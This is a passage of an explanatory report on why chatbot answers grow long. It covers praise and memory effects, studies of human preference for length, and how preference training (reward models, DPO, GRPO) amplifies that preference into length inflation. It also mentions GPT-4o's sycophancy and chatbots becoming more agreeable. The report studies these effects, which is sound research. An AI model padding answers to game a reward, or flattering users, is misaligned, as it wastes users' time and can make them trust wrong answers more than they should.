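To help separate the possible effects of praise, suppose two users ask a chatbot the same question about git. One gets a 40-word answer and the other a 600-word answer. Both reply "Perfect, thanks" and then ask the same second question. In a second copy of each chat, the user replies with a neutral "OK" instead.

If praise leads the model to continue in the same style, it should help keep the short answers short and the long answers long. If praise makes the model write more, both should get longer. If praise has no effect, the length of the next answer shouldn't depend on whether the user writes "Perfect, thanks" or "OK". The table gives invented lengths, in words, for the second answer under each possibility.

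| What praise does | 40-word answer, "OK" | 40-word answer, "Perfect, thanks" | 600-word answer, "OK" | 600-word answer, "Perfect, thanks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 90 | 400 | 400 |
| Confirms the style | 90 | 60 | 400 | 500 |
| Adds words | 90 | 120 | 400 | 500 |

In the chats that began with a long answer, the last two possibilities give the same result, so someone who praised only long answers couldn't tell whether the praise had confirmed the style or added words. The chats that began with a short answer would distinguish the two, because confirming the style would shorten the next answer, while adding words would lengthen it.

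The table also shows why praise can seem to have an effect when it has none. Even in the first row, the user who praises a 600-word answer gets another long one. The earlier answer is still in the context and can keep the next one long whatever the user says about it. The user might naturally think the praise led to the second long answer.

Plain praise seems most likely to make the model keep its current style, since "perfect" gives it no reason to change anything. Answers would then stay about the same length, whether short or long. Praise could therefore make a wordy chat harder to shorten, but it wouldn't make each answer longer than the last. This account is an inference from how models use their context, not an experimental result.

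### Memory between sessions

Any effect of earlier answers or praise normally ends with the chat, unless a memory feature saves notes about the user and adds them to the context of later sessions. Willison (2023) described an apparent trial of such a feature in ChatGPT, meant to pick up "details and preferences" from chats, such as "Always code in Python".

A saved preference about length could affect unrelated requests. Suppose a student praises a detailed thesis plan, and the system saves the note "prefers thorough explanations" without limiting it to that task. A week later, the student asks how to undo a commit. The model reads the note along with the question and gives a 300-word answer when one line would have been enough. A "prefers short answers" note would have the opposite effect, and might lead the model to omit a warning that the student needed.

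Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* describes a study in which 38 people used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks. Four of the five models the researchers tested became more agreeable when they had context from the user's conversations. The largest increase came when the model had a short profile of the user in its memory. The study measured agreement, not length, so the effect of saved preferences on length remains an inference.

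If saved notes lengthen answers, they would do so from the first turn of a session. A user might notice answers getting longer over several weeks, even though their length stayed the same within each chat. Starting a new chat would remove the old answers from the context but not the saved notes. To check whether the notes were lengthening answers, the user could ask the same question in two new chats, one with memory on and one with it off.

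## Whether people prefer longer answers

The common explanation for long answers assumes that people rate longer answers higher. But people may choose a longer answer even if they say other qualities matter more and they learn less from it, so their choices, their stated preferences and what helps them need separate evidence. For example, a student comparing two explanations of a sorting algorithm might pick the longer one because it looks thorough, say in a survey that accuracy matters most, and still be unable to write the code.

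### What people choose

The most detailed evidence on which answers people choose comes from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a new analysis of PRISM, a public collection of ratings. The analysis covers 29,347 answers that 21 models gave to 1,396 people in late 2023. Participants completed a survey about what mattered to them in a chatbot's answers, then held up to seven conversations each, some on any subject they liked and others about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

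The researchers estimated how much length counted toward these ratings with a regression, which in simplified form is:

rating = conversation baseline + (length weight × length) + effects of eleven other features + effect of the model + effect of the answer's position + chance

Each conversation has its own baseline, so the method compares only answers to the same message, rated by the same person. This prevents a generous rater or an easy question from distorting the result. The other features include how closely the answer relates to the message, whether it uses lists and headings, and whether it contains a refusal. The researchers measured length on a logarithmic scale, so going from 50 words to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 200.

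Length had the largest weight of the twelve features. An answer that was one standard deviation longer (a typical difference between answers to the same message) got 5.56 more points, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the message, the next largest weight. The median gap between a person's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation was 52 points, so a typical difference in length accounted for only about a tenth of it. In later turns, where participants rated two answers from the same model, longer answers were still rated higher, but the weight of length was only 1.84 points.

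These figures show a preference for longer answers, but they don't prove length bias. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, but nobody checked whether the answers were correct or complete. The regression adjusts for some features of the text, but its length weight may still include the value of useful extra content.

Other comparisons show a more modest preference for longer answers. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that people had chosen the longer answer in 58% of the answer pairs in a dataset from Anthropic.

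The preference may also weaken as answers get longer. When Zhao and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices, its scores rose steadily with length among short answers, then levelled off among longer ones and sometimes fell slightly. The median answer in the PRISM data had only 57 words. People who prefer 100 words to 50 may not prefer 600 to 300, which is closer to the choice users of current chatbots face.

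### What people say they want

The PRISM survey asked people to rate the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy, helpfulness and safety from 0 to 100, but didn't ask about length. Participants also commented on the conversations in their own words, and the researchers searched these comments for phrases such as "too long" and "more detail". They found that 24% of participants had asked for longer or more detailed answers at least once, while 7% had asked for shorter ones. People also praised detail much more often than brevity, as described earlier.

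The real shares are probably higher, because the search found only about a fifth of the requests that a human reader identified. The imbalance may also be specific to these chatbots. About one in eight of their answers stopped mid-sentence because the model had reached its output limit. People have more reason to ask for more after a 57-word answer, or one that was cut off, than after a 500-word answer.

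The comments did help predict how people rated length. The researchers scored each participant's other conversations by subtracting the share with requests for longer answers from the share with requests for shorter ones. When this score was one standard deviation higher, the length weight was 0.78 points lower. The relationship also held when they used only earlier conversations, so what people had already said helped predict their later ratings. If the trend continued, length would carry almost no weight for a person who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations, but few people came close to that.

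The survey was less informative. The researchers measured what each person cared about most by comparing each importance rating with that person's average. These relative priorities added no detectable information about the length weight (p = 0.171). The original ratings did add some (p = 0.006), mainly because people who thought it important that answers reflect their values gave less weight to length. The researchers hadn't expected this pattern, so it needs confirmation.

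People may still know how long they want answers to be. A person who cares about accuracy might want a long answer with evidence or a single correct sentence, and the PRISM survey had no direct question about length where they could say which. People who mentioned length in their own words did reveal something about their later choices, and answers to a direct question might do the same.

People's stated views on length can also differ from how they read. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), eleven people put health questions to chatbots, one of which tended to give long answers. They often said they had scanned these answers for relevant information, whereas participants in an earlier study with shorter answers more often read them in full. But when asked about length, they tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. Only one of ten directly answered the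 chatbot's clarifying questions, compared with nearly everyone in the earlier study. The sample is small, so this is only suggestive, but people may value text they don't fully read and may miss a question inside it.

### How much people and tasks differ

Some people can prefer shorter answers even when the average preference is for longer ones. The PRISM researchers estimated how much the length weight varied between people, using a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings. The average weight was 0.23, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people have weights between 0.06 and 0.40, and about 9% have a negative weight, meaning they prefer shorter answers when the other measured features are the same.

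Each person's preference also varied from one conversation to the next, about as much as preferences differed between people. If both sources of variation are combined, again assuming a bell curve, the shorter answer would have the advantage in about one conversation in six. These estimates depend on the statistical model. A second method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm that people differ consistently in how they weigh length.

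Even if the differences are real, they are hard to measure for any one person. The researchers split each participant's conversations into two halves at random and estimated the weights separately in each. The two sets of estimates were almost unrelated, because a median of six conversations per person is too few to estimate the weights reliably. When the researchers used people's comments to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, accuracy rose by only 0.13 percentage points from 65.8%. A company that wanted to adjust answer length to each user would probably need much more data on each person, or would have to ask them.

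How much length counted depended partly on the request. Length counted for 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial topics than in those on a subject the participant chose, and it also counted for more when the opening message was longer. Borisov and colleagues cite research in which users often preferred short answers for simple tasks.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a paper on how AI assistants could remember people's preferences, describes more evidence of this kind. For most requests, people found shorter replies at least as efficient and about as helpful. But a reply can be too short even for a simple task. When people set timers and reminders, they found a bare confirmation least helpful. The social setting can matter too. In one study the paper describes, a wordy restaurant recommendation made people more comfortable with their decision when dining with friends, but not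 when dining alone. The paper also predicts that people who enjoy complicated thinking will prefer detailed replies.

### Longer explanations and confidence

Readers who can't check an answer may take a long explanation as a sign that the answer is correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 179 people. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some explanations were long, some were short, and some gave only the answer with a statement of confidence, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, one of the three models, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

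Participants were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer. The data were 25 times as likely if explanation length affected confidence as if it didn't. But long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct answer and one wrong answer, both with long explanations, a participant had a 54% chance of being more confident in the correct one. Without explanations, the chance was 57%, and guessing would give 50%.

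This experiment comes closer to isolating length than the PRISM ratings do, because each model chose its answer before writing the explanation, so a longer explanation didn't make the answer more likely to be right. But longer explanations also contained more reasons, which participants may have found convincing. Steyvers and colleagues also measured confidence rather than preference. People who trust a longer answer more would probably rate it higher too, but the experiment didn't test that.

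The participants generally lacked specialist knowledge of the subjects. When they answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5's help, they got 51% right, about the same as the model's own 52%. An expert might use the extra text to find a mistake, so a longer explanation could lower their confidence in a wrong answer. The models are also several generations old, although a reader who can't check the answer has the same problem with a newer model.

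A few words about the model's confidence helped participants more than a long explanation did. Participants were much less confident when the model wrote "I am not sure" than when it wrote "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where this wording matched the model's internal estimate of how likely its answer was to be right, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

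*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared different types of AI explanations and found no evidence that they substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The study varied the style of the explanations and didn't isolate their length, so it doesn't contradict the result of Steyvers and colleagues. But it is a reason not to assume that result holds for every kind of explanation.

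### Whether longer answers help people understand

A rating given straight after reading can't show whether an answer was useful. In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) looked at what students did after receiving an answer. They used 16,851 exchanges between students in a university AI course and a tutor running on GPT-4o mini. A language model labelled the exchanges, and its labels for confusion and understanding closely matched those of two human readers on a sample.

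The researchers found 1,718 cases, from 152 students, in which a student was still confused after an answer and the tutor tried again. They counted the student as still confused after the second try if, in the next message, the student repeated or rephrased the question or made the same mistake. They counted the student as having understood if the student said so or moved on to a new topic without any sign of confusion.

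The tutor's answers averaged 442 words, and students were less likely to show understanding after longer ones. Students showed understanding in 11.7% of cases overall. The share was 16.2% in the quarter of cases with the shortest answers and 6.1% in the quarter with the longest. Each extra 100 words was associated with 20% lower odds of showing understanding, equivalent to a drop from 11.7% to about 9.6%, and with 10% higher odds of renewed confusion.

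The difficulty of the problem could explain this association. Suppose one student has misread a line of code and another doesn't understand the algorithm. The tutor can correct the first student in a few sentences, but it will probably write a long explanation for the second, who is also more likely to remain confused. Longer answers would then be associated with less understanding even if their length did no harm. The analysis adjusted for examples and encouraging language in the answers, but not for how hard the problem was.

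The measure of understanding could also misclassify students. A student who changes the subject may have understood the answer or given up. A student who understands a long answer and asks about part of it out of interest would count as neither confused nor understanding, unless the message said that the answer made sense. Longer answers give students more to ask about, so the measure could understate how useful those answers are.

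By contrast, when the tutor's answer contained an analogy, comparison or example, the odds that the student understood were about twice as high as for an answer of the same length without one. Only 90 of the 1,718 answers contained one, so the estimate is uncertain. If this association and the one with length both reflect real effects, a confused student would gain from an extra sentence that gives a good example, but not from extra length in general.

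### Length as a sign of quality

Readers often can't judge an answer directly, so it matters whether length is a reliable clue to quality. Two sets of experiments described earlier compared the two on tasks where researchers could score the answers. In one, simulated users gave a model its instruction in pieces, across six kinds of text task. In the other, Teja and colleagues asked models questions about pictures. Both teams sorted responses by length into five equal groups and compared the scores. The table gives the average scores out of 100, and the picture scores cover the eleven open models.

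| Length of responses | Pictures, material given in one turn | Pictures, material given over several turns | Text tasks, instruction given in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest fifth | 55.8 | 49.3 | 40.7 |
| Second fifth | 57.7 | 48.4 | 40.8 |
| Middle fifth | 58.9 | 46.5 | 40.1 |
| Fourth fifth | 54.4 | 44.7 | 38.6 |
| Longest fifth | 40.8 | 41.0 | 35.6 |

The longest responses had the lowest average score in all three columns. Medium-length responses did best when a model received the picture and question in a single turn, and the shortest did best when the material came over several turns. Teja and colleagues suggest that in a single turn, the extra words let the model describe the scene and check how its objects relate to each other, but that when the material arrives in parts, the extra words are mostly hedging. They warn against penalising length everywhere, because that could remove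 useful reasoning along with the padding.

Results varied by task and model. Among the text tasks, the shortest responses scored clearly higher than the longest on Python programs, at 55.3 against 42.5. Writing commands that call other software was the only task that didn't favour short responses, with scores of 41.5 for the shortest group, 54.2 for the middle group and 50.8 for the longest. On the picture questions, when everything was given in one turn, the commercial model GPT-5.6-Luna did best in the shortest fifth of its responses, while Gemini-3.7-Flash, also commercial, did best in its second-longest fifth.

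The text results are better evidence about length because they compare ten runs of the same model on the same instruction, so harder tasks can't explain the difference. Teja and colleagues compared each model's responses across different questions, so the longest responses may be answers to the hardest questions. Neither analysis shows that cutting words from a response would improve it.

Length can still be a clue to how reliable a response is, even if it doesn't cause the errors. Someone who treated the longest responses in these experiments as the most reliable would usually have been wrong. This may not apply to open-ended requests, such as a plan for a trip, where a longer answer may cover more of what the person needs. The experiments tested picture questions with answers of a few words, and programs that either work or don't.

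### When a preference for length makes sense

Extra detail can give readers evidence to check a claim, steps they need in order to act, or a warning about when the advice doesn't apply. If someone asks what to take for a sprained ankle, "ibuprofen" is a short answer that will suit many people. A longer answer that warns people who take blood thinners to ask a doctor first is better, even for a reader who turns out not to need the warning. That reader can skip it, while someone who needs it wouldn't see it in the shorter answer.

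The PRISM ratings partly fit this defence. Length mattered more when the opening message was longer and when the topic was controversial. A long message often contains more to answer, and a controversial topic has more than one side to explain. If people rewarded length purely out of habit, there would be no obvious reason for its weight to vary with the message or topic.

But the people who rated these answers were paid to read and compare several of them, so they had little reason to mind the extra reading, and they usually didn't have to act on what they read. A programmer trying to fix a broken website, however, has to find the one relevant command among the paragraphs. The same person might rate a 300-word answer highly in a study and find it irritating at work. People can also trust long explanations more than they should, as the confidence experiment showed.

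The preference for longer answers is therefore probably part reasonable and part bias, but the ratings don't show how much of each. Comparing three versions of the same answer would help separate the two: the original, a copy with a useful warning added, and a copy with the same number of extra words that only repeat the original. Raters would be rewarding useful detail if they preferred only the copy with the warning to the original, and length itself if they also preferred the repetitive copy.

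## How preference training turns ratings into longer answers

Raters have a fairly mild preference for longer answers. In the Anthropic comparisons mentioned earlier, people chose the longer of two answers 58% of the time. Preference training turns these choices into scores, then pushes the model toward the highest-scoring answers instead of matching the rate at which people chose longer ones. The preference for length can grow at both steps, which may help explain why a model writes 300 words when one line would do.

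### From choices to scores

The score that the reward model gives an answer is called its reward. The usual link between these rewards and people's choices between pairs of answers is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, and r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point difference in reward gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a three-point difference gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model's weights so that this formula gives the highest probability to the choices people made.

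The choices don't record why raters preferred an answer. Even if they preferred longer answers for something useful in them, the reward model may just learn to reward length, since that also improves its predictions.

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question equally well in 100 words or in 400. If the reward model adds 0.2 for every extra 100 words, the longer answer scores 0.6 higher. Since σ(0.6) is about 0.65, the formula predicts that the longer answer will win about 65% of comparisons.

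### From scores to a habit

When the chat model then trains on these rewards, the ideal result has an exact formula, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, state in a slightly different notation:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / τ)

π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π*(y) is the probability after ideal training. r(y) is the answer's reward, and τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": after working out the right-hand side for every possible answer, one rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

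Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give the 100-word and the 400-word answer, and τ is 0.1. The longer answer's lead of 0.6 then gives it odds of exp(0.6 / 0.1) = exp(6), or about 403 to 1. The trained model therefore gives the longer answer about 99.8% of the time, even though people would choose it in only 65% of comparisons. Similarly, a canteen that wanted to please as many diners as possible would serve everyone the large portion if 65% of them preferred it.

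The size of this effect depends on τ. If τ were 1, the model would give the longer answer 65% of the time, matching the raters. At 0.3, it would do so 88% of the time. As Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying all the rewards by a number has the same effect as dividing the penalty's strength by that number, so a value of τ means little without knowing the scale of the rewards.

A real model can write answers of many lengths, not just two. Suppose the lengths of its answers before training follow a bell curve with an average of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100. With the same reward for length and the same τ, the ideal average after training is 500 words, which is longer than about 98% of the starting answers. Training can therefore produce answers of a length that the starting model rarely wrote and raters rarely saw.

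Real training only approximates the ideal. Developers stop after a limited number of updates and usually cap answer length, and the model learns only from the answers it happens to write. The 99.8% figure therefore shows how a mild preference can become a near-constant behavior, but it doesn't predict how any particular chatbot will behave.

The penalty does matter in practice, though. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a model to summarise forum posts with and without it. The summaries averaged 51 in length with the penalty and 220 without it, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58% of the time.

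### The experiments that traced rewards to length

The founding study of this effect is by Singhal and colleagues, who trained versions of Llama, an open model with 7 billion weights, on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions with answers ranked by visitors' votes. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both answers, one of them after being told to be unhelpful or something similar, so no person chose between them.

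Answers grew longer in all three cases. The averages probably understate the growth on WebGPT and Stack, because the test cut off every answer at about 256 tokens and the averages after training were close to that limit.

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain in reward came from length by sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each band. Better answers of the same length would have raised rewards within the bands. If the model had mainly learned to write more, most of the gain would have come from answers moving into longer bands.

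In a second experiment, they removed the reward model and rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length, using the formula 1 − |length / target − 1|. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated raters built from OpenAI models then compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model. The last two columns of the table show how often the trained models won.

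| Training data | Average tokens before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins with the learned reward | Wins with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from length. The 2% not due to length is an uncertain figure, because few answers after training were as short as those before it, which left little to compare within each length band. When Singhal and colleagues repeated the training with a stronger penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share not due to length rose to 15%. Stack's higher share may be partly due to the length cap, since its answers started close to the limit and had little room to grow.

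The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets, although it didn't depend on the answers' content. By this measure, a simple length target could replace most of what the reward models had learned from people's choices.

One of the WebGPT questions was why adults don't roll out of bed. Before training, the model answered in one sentence that adults have developed the muscle memory to keep still in their sleep. After training, it gave much the same reason, then added six more sentences about the discomfort of moving while asleep, the risk of injury, people who like to stay in one position, and medical conditions and their treatments, ending with the conclusion that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. The longer answer mentions more topics but explains less clearly why adults don't roll out of bed.

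Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in Anthropic's data, where their reward model tended to score longer answers higher. The size of the effect varied a good deal between models, even though the preferences came from the same collection. Ordinary training lengthened one model's answers by 34%, but two others' by only 2% and 7%. When they used a reward model designed to separate length from quality, the 34% rise fell to 14%.

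### Why reward models learn length so readily

The preference data that Singhal and colleagues used favored longer answers only slightly. The longer answer was preferred in 56% of pairs in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. But when they generated eight answers to the same request, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation.

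To find the reason, the researchers tracked how confident the reward model was about each pair during training. For most pairs its confidence stayed near zero, so it could hardly tell which answer had won. The pairs it predicted confidently and correctly were mostly those where the longer answer had won. When it was confidently wrong, people had usually chosen the shorter answer. Length is easy to detect, but judging whether an explanation is correct takes knowledge that a small reward model may not have, so the model relies on length more than people do.

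Zhao and colleagues found a similar imbalance in 2025. Their reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B picked the preferred answer in 81% of pairs where people had chosen the longer one, but in only 57% where they had chosen the shorter one. For a reward model based on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 81% and 48%, the second of which is slightly below chance.

They also trained a much smaller model to predict an answer's reward from its length alone. Its predictions rose in nearly a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then began to level off as described earlier. The constant 0.2 per 100 words in the worked example is therefore a simplification. If reward stops rising at some length, training doesn't favor answers longer than that.

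The 100-token figure probably reflects the data, which came from a collection of Anthropic conversations with short answers. A reward model trained on longer answers may level off only at much greater lengths, and the newer experiments described below suggest that some don't level off even at 1,000 tokens.

Singhal and colleagues also tried to stop answers from growing longer. Some of their changes were to the second stage, where the chat model learns from the rewards. They strengthened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, rescaled the rewards, deducted reward for length, or left long answers out of training. On WebGPT, the versions that worked cut the average answer from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. But answers were still longer than before training in every case, and the rewards were lower. Deducting reward for length or leaving out long answers often stopped the model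 from improving at all.

Changing the preference data itself had more varied results. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often by similar margins. This worked very well on Stack, where average length fell to 148 tokens, below the starting 203, and the simulated raters preferred these answers to those from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the new reward model picked the winner only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, which suggests that the original had learned little besides length. On RLCD, reward still correlated with length at 0.62 after balancing. Later methods for removing the bias build on these attempts.

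In another test, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness instead of helpfulness. It gave slightly higher rewards to shorter answers, perhaps because refusing to answer is both short and harmless. Training the chat model on these rewards didn't lengthen its answers. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't make answers longer by itself, but it does when the rewards favour length.

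### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers use a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. It relies on the formula for ideal training, which also works in reverse. If one knows how probable an answer is before and after training, one can work out the reward that would have produced the change:

r(y) = τ · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant

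π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y. The constant is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other in the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can then train the chat model directly on people's choices. Each update makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and the model never writes new answers for scoring.

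Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that preference training can make answers much longer than the ones people chose. They trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on Anthropic's conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. Chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for the conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 for the summaries. After training, the model's answers were about twice as long on average. For the conversations, most of the growth came within the first tenth of a pass through the data. A weaker penalty led to longer answers, as the formula for ideal training predicts.

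Park and colleagues then used the reversed formula to calculate the rewards implied by the trained model. These rewards had little or no relationship with length among the answers in the training data, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward among the model's new answers. A developer who checked for length bias only on the original pairs would have missed it. The bias appeared at lengths that were rare in the training data, and the earlier bell-curve example suggests that a model can end up producing answers of such lengths.

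*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues mathematically that the method is itself sensitive to length. One way to see why is to look at the logarithm in the reversed formula, which is a sum with one term per token. A longer answer has more terms, so small changes in each can add up to a larger change in reward. A version of the method designed to reduce this sensitivity produced answers 10–40% shorter and performed better.

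DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets in Singhal and colleagues' study. Average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. The increases were smaller than with a separate reward model, but leaving that model out isn't enough to prevent longer answers.

### Newer training methods

These early experiments used small models that wrote short answers. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent evidence in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on requests from a large public collection of chatbot comparisons, using a reward model from 2025. They turned off the models' reasoning mode, so the figures reflect the answers a user would see.

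Their training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same request, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. If longer answers earn more reward, the model's answers get longer on average, and an answer has to be even longer to score above the group's average in the next round.

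On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests judged by an AI, the 8-billion-parameter model's average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and the 4-billion-parameter model's grew from 1,139 to 2,374. Length rose throughout training without levelling off. Ordinary preference training can therefore double the length of visible answers even when they are already long.

Human raters are expensive, so developers increasingly use AI feedback, in which a language model judges the answers. They may also give the judge a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. A rubric might reduce length bias by focusing the judge on specific qualities, but it can also favour answers that cover more points.

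*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared three sources of reward for training the same Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. The model's output averaged 3,792 tokens before training and grew by 11% with a learned reward model, 12% with an AI judge and 9% with an AI judge using rubrics. These differences are too small to show that any one source controls length better, but neither AI feedback nor rubrics prevented the growth.

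These totals include the model's reasoning, so they don't show how much the visible answers grew. Suppose 2,800 of the original tokens were reasoning and about 1,000 were the answer. The user would see about 40% more text if all the growth with the learned reward model was in the answer, but no change if it was all in the reasoning. The evidence that AI feedback and rubrics lengthen visible answers is therefore weaker than the evidence that learned reward models do.

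*λ-GRPO* (2025) goes further and describes a strong length bias as almost universal in modern preference training. That claim is too broad, because the harmlessness rewards didn't lengthen answers and balanced preferences shortened them on Stack. These experiments also used open models without the corrections that a company might add before releasing a product. The companies behind the leading chatbots rarely publish their training methods in enough detail for outsiders to check. Borisov and colleagues found large differences in excess text between 76 models, which could mean that some companies control length much better than others.

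### Growth in hidden reasoning

Models that reason before answering often learn from a different kind of reward. On a maths problem, a program can check the final answer and give one point if it's right and none if it's wrong. This score doesn't depend on people's taste for long answers, but the reasoning may still get longer.

*Cliff* (2026) concludes that GRPO lengthens output only when correct attempts are longer than incorrect ones. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same push, upward if the attempt did better than the group's average and downward if it did worse. Suppose a model makes two correct attempts of 1,000 tokens each and two wrong ones of 600 each. The upward pushes cover 2,000 tokens and the downward pushes 1,200, so training lengthens later attempts. If the wrong attempts were longer, training would shorten later attempts.

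Li and colleagues trained a reasoning model with 7 billion weights on maths problems in this way, and its output became shorter on one test and longer on another. On a difficult competition from 2024, its average output fell from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens, and its score rose from 52.4% to 57.1%. On an easier set of problems, its output rose from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, while its score stayed at 92.1%.

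Some of the growth in reasoning is therefore wasted, but it has a different cause from the growth in visible answers. A user who sees only the final answer may notice a longer wait or a higher bill but has no extra text to read.

### Whether the longer answers are better

Answers may get longer after training because they get better. Zhao and colleagues accept that people may value detail, which takes more words, so the right correlation between length and preference may not be zero. An example from Singhal and colleagues supports this. In a multiple-choice question, the model had to choose which mixture a strong magnet would separate. Before training, it answered only "paper cups and plastic cups". After training, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and explained why the other options were wrong.

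Training with a reward based only on length produced the same improvement. This result is not conclusive, because the simulated raters may themselves favour longer answers. If they do, the test shows only that both kinds of training produce answers that appeal to the same bias.

A comparison in the same experiment suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Singhal and colleagues also had the starting model write eight answers to each request and picked the longest. On WebGPT, the longest answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons with the model's ordinary answers. The model trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens but won 56%. If the raters had cared only about length, the longest of the eight should have won more often.

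Training for length must therefore have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to add content to make its answers longer. Without the penalty, the length-only model wrote longer answers on WebGPT (167 tokens) but won less often (53%). The extra length may have added some useful detail, but ordinary training produced answers almost twice as long as those from the length-only reward, and they won only two percentage points more often.

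Better evidence comes from training that improves answers without lengthening them. An AI judge's Arena-Hard score for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 77.2 to 90.6 with ordinary training, and answers averaged 2,343 tokens. When Li and colleagues added a form of length control, the model scored 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the improvement didn't require answers twice as long. Weng and colleagues likewise kept 98–102% of the gain in quality with about 30% fewer tokens than ordinary training, although their token counts include reasoning.

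These scores come from AI judges, but Shen and colleagues also had human raters compare a limited sample. The raters favoured the model trained with the length-corrected reward over the ordinary one, giving it a score of 57% when ties counted as half a win.

Penalizing length can still make answers worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights and deducted a fixed amount of reward for every token. Its answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and fewer of its answers to open-ended factual questions were correct. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The same training without the deduction left both confidence and accuracy about where they had started, so the deduction probably caused the harm. A test that measured only length and overall preference could have missed this harm.

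## What live ratings and engagement add

The experiments on preference training mostly used choices by hired raters, website visitors or other models. Companies can also learn from people using the finished product, who click a thumbs-up, tap a heart, ask another question or leave. Some of these signals measure approval and others measure engagement.

### From a click to a new model

If the programmer who wanted to undo a commit gets a 300-word answer and clicks the thumbs-up, the company's software stores the rating with the answer. Unlike praise typed in the chat, the click doesn't affect the model's next answer.

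The click can affect later answers only if the company uses it to train a new version. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this process for GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trained the model on examples of ideal answers, then used reinforcement learning with several rewards, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. It tested the new version on fixed sets of questions and had its own staff try it. Finally, it gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test and compared thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and "usage patterns".

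Thumbs ratings can therefore influence a model twice. Old ratings can be part of the reward, and new ones can help OpenAI decide whether to release the model. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much weight it gives the ratings at either stage.

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a user's rating could take weeks or months to have any effect. It would be one of a huge number of ratings, and the new version would go to everyone, not just that user. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised a way for users to "give real-time feedback to directly influence their interactions". Such feedback could change the next answer, presumably by adding an instruction to the context, since retraining the model after every rating would be impractical.

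### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

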